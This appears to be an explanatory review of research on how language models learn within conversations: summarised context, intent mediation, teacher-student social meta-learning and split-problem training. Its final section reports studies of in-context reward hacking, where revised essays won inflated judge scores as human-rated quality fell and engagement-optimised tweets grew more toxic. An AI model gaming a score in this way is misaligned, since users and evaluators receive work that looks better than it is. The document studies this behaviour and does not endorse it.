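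Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. Removing the whole conversation made the replies much worse, so the models did use their context. A summary seems to keep what is useful in an old reply while giving the model less to copy, which may also be why LaMer did better with reflections than with the full record. The comparison relies on GPT-5 to judge quality, and in the main test the earlier replies came from recorded conversations rather than from the models being tested.

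Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models fail in these conversations because they misunderstand the user, not because they lack ability. When they added a mediator that uses past interactions to rewrite a user's messages as explicit instructions, the performance loss shrank significantly. Most models can do the tasks when the instructions are complete, but working out what a particular user means is much of what a model has to learn during a conversation, and here the mediator did that for the model.

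### Learning from a teacher

The inner loop's weakness in conversation is unsurprising if the outer loop rewards only single replies. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that common kinds of post-training may reduce a model's ability to use language feedback. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, puts whole conversations into the outer loop. Psychologists use the term "social meta-learning" for the way children learn how to learn from other people.

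The method trains a student model by having it talk to a teacher model:

1. Give both models a competition mathematics problem, and give only the teacher the correct answer.
2. Let the student reply with an attempt or a question, and let the teacher respond with guidance.
3. Continue until the student solves the problem or has had four rounds.
4. Give the whole conversation a reward of 1 if the student succeeded and 0 if it didn't.
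5. Compare eight conversations about the same problem, and adjust the student's weights so that replies from the more successful ones become more likely. Then move on to another problem.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, and step 5 is the outer loop. The situation at round t is sₜ = (cₜ, kₜ), where cₜ is the conversation so far and kₜ is what only the teacher knows. The student draws its reply from π(reply | cₜ; θ), so the teacher's knowledge can influence the reply only through the teacher's words. The hidden answer is like the hidden pay-out rates of a slot machine, except that the teacher can describe the answer.

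Cook and colleagues trained a student model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on 2,000 math problems and tested it on 500 others. The teacher was an unchanged copy of the same model. Training conversations had at most four rounds, but the trained student kept improving for up to ten. They also trained another copy on single replies, with four times as many attempts per problem. This copy did about as well as the student on the first reply but fell further behind as the conversation went on. The training had therefore improved the student's use of the conversation as well as its math.

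Transfer to programming supports the same conclusion. In this test, the teacher based its feedback on the results of running the student's code. A student trained only on mathematics did about as well as the original model on its first attempt, but improved more over the following rounds. Training on programming also helped students use feedback on mathematics.

Cook and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answer after each of the teacher's messages. The loss showed no clear trend for the original model, but it fell over the conversation for a model trained to imitate successful ten-round conversations. A falling loss is a more direct sign of learning than a rising success rate, because it measures how far each message has moved the model towards the correct answer, even when the model's reply is still wrong.

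The training also helped with Laban and colleagues' split problems, even though every training problem was given in full in the first message. The table gives scores out of 100 after training on mathematics.

| Test | Original model | Reinforcement learning on single replies | Social meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, complete | 92.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Mathematics, in pieces | 62.7 | 63.7 | 69.9 |

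Cook and colleagues report that the student also did better on programming problems given in pieces, although it had trained only on mathematics. After training, splitting a mathematics problem into pieces still lowered the student's score by 24 points, compared with 29 before training.

Asking questions is the conversational form of exploration. With social meta-learning alone, the student was slow to learn to ask them. Cook and colleagues therefore added an earlier training stage. They replaced some of the student's wrong replies with questions and trained it on the resulting conversations. They were most likely to replace replies in the early rounds. To make the questions useful, they let the student see the teacher's private knowledge while it wrote them. After both stages, the student gave far fewer early answers on the split problems and was more than five times as likely to ask for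 clarification.

These results are good evidence that an outer loop can strengthen learning within a conversation, but they don't show that the student learns from reward during the conversation. The teacher's messages contain facts and advice, and every earlier attempt in the context is a failure, as in LaMer. A stronger teacher at test time helped the student much more than a stronger teacher during training, which suggests that the content of the messages matters a good deal. The experiments also had fixed goals and answers that a program could check, unlike many requests from real users.

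Two other training methods address the split problems more directly. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running memory instead of rereading the whole conversation. The training used split versions of simple arithmetic problems, but the models also improved on harder mathematics and questions about long texts. They kept an advantage even when given the full history at test time, so the training apparently improved how they combined information as well as shortening what they read.

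*Found in Conversation* (2026) trains a model to put off answering in the middle rounds, then to answer the last message as if it had received the complete instruction at once. This largely closed the gap between multi-round and single-message performance, using only the model's own single-reply behaviour as a guide to the answers. The result is encouraging for chatbot reliability, but it is weak evidence for an inner reinforcement learner. Waiting for all the facts is a fixed strategy that the weights can store, and a model can follow it without learning anything from the user's approval.

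### What if the feedback is wrong?

A model that optimises for the feedback in its context should do so even when the feedback is flawed. If a judge gives higher marks to longer essays whatever their quality, a good reinforcement learner will write longer essays. Song and colleagues' model may have done something similar when its reward for guessing an abstract didn't penalise extra words. In this failure, known as reward hacking or over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stays level or falls. This would be bad for users, but it would also be evidence that the model was learning from the score.

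Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, looked for reward hacking in the revision of 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge, giving written advice and scores from 1 to 10, and another acted as the author, revising the essay five times. They used GPT-3.5 for both roles, then GPT-4. Human readers scored each version by the same criteria without seeing the earlier ones.

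With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell at the last revision. Grammar and punctuation was the only area where both the judge's scores and the human scores kept improving. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the later revisions.

Pan and colleagues argue that this happens because the author and judge share the same weaknesses, so the author drifts towards essays that both wrongly consider good. One of their checks makes this explanation less convincing. When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier advice and revisions, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a weakness in how GPT-3.5 judges writing, these scores should have been too high as well. Seeing the history seems to have inflated the first judge's scores, perhaps because it could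 see the author following its advice.

The gap was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when one saw more than the other. This held even when the longer history exceeded a shared history that did produce a gap, so a long context alone isn't enough to cause the problem.

The experiment shows that scores in a context window can diverge from quality while the weights stay fixed. It is weaker evidence that the author was pursuing the score, because the author also received written advice and may have followed that instead, as the model did with the dinner invitation. A cleaner test would give the author only a number from a judge with a hidden rule, such as adding two points for every mention of the weather. If the essays gradually mentioned the weather more often, and the effect reversed when the judge deducted the points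 instead, the author would have learned from the reward.

Pan and colleagues describe two other studies from about the same time. In one, repeated self-revision inflated the scores that the evaluating model gave. In the other, a model revised tweets to increase engagement, which also made them more toxic. The second result shows a different danger, because a score can measure engagement correctly and still leave out something people care about. A user's approval has both weaknesses, since people sometimes approve of a wrong answer that sounds convincing and can't object to a side effect they haven't noticed.
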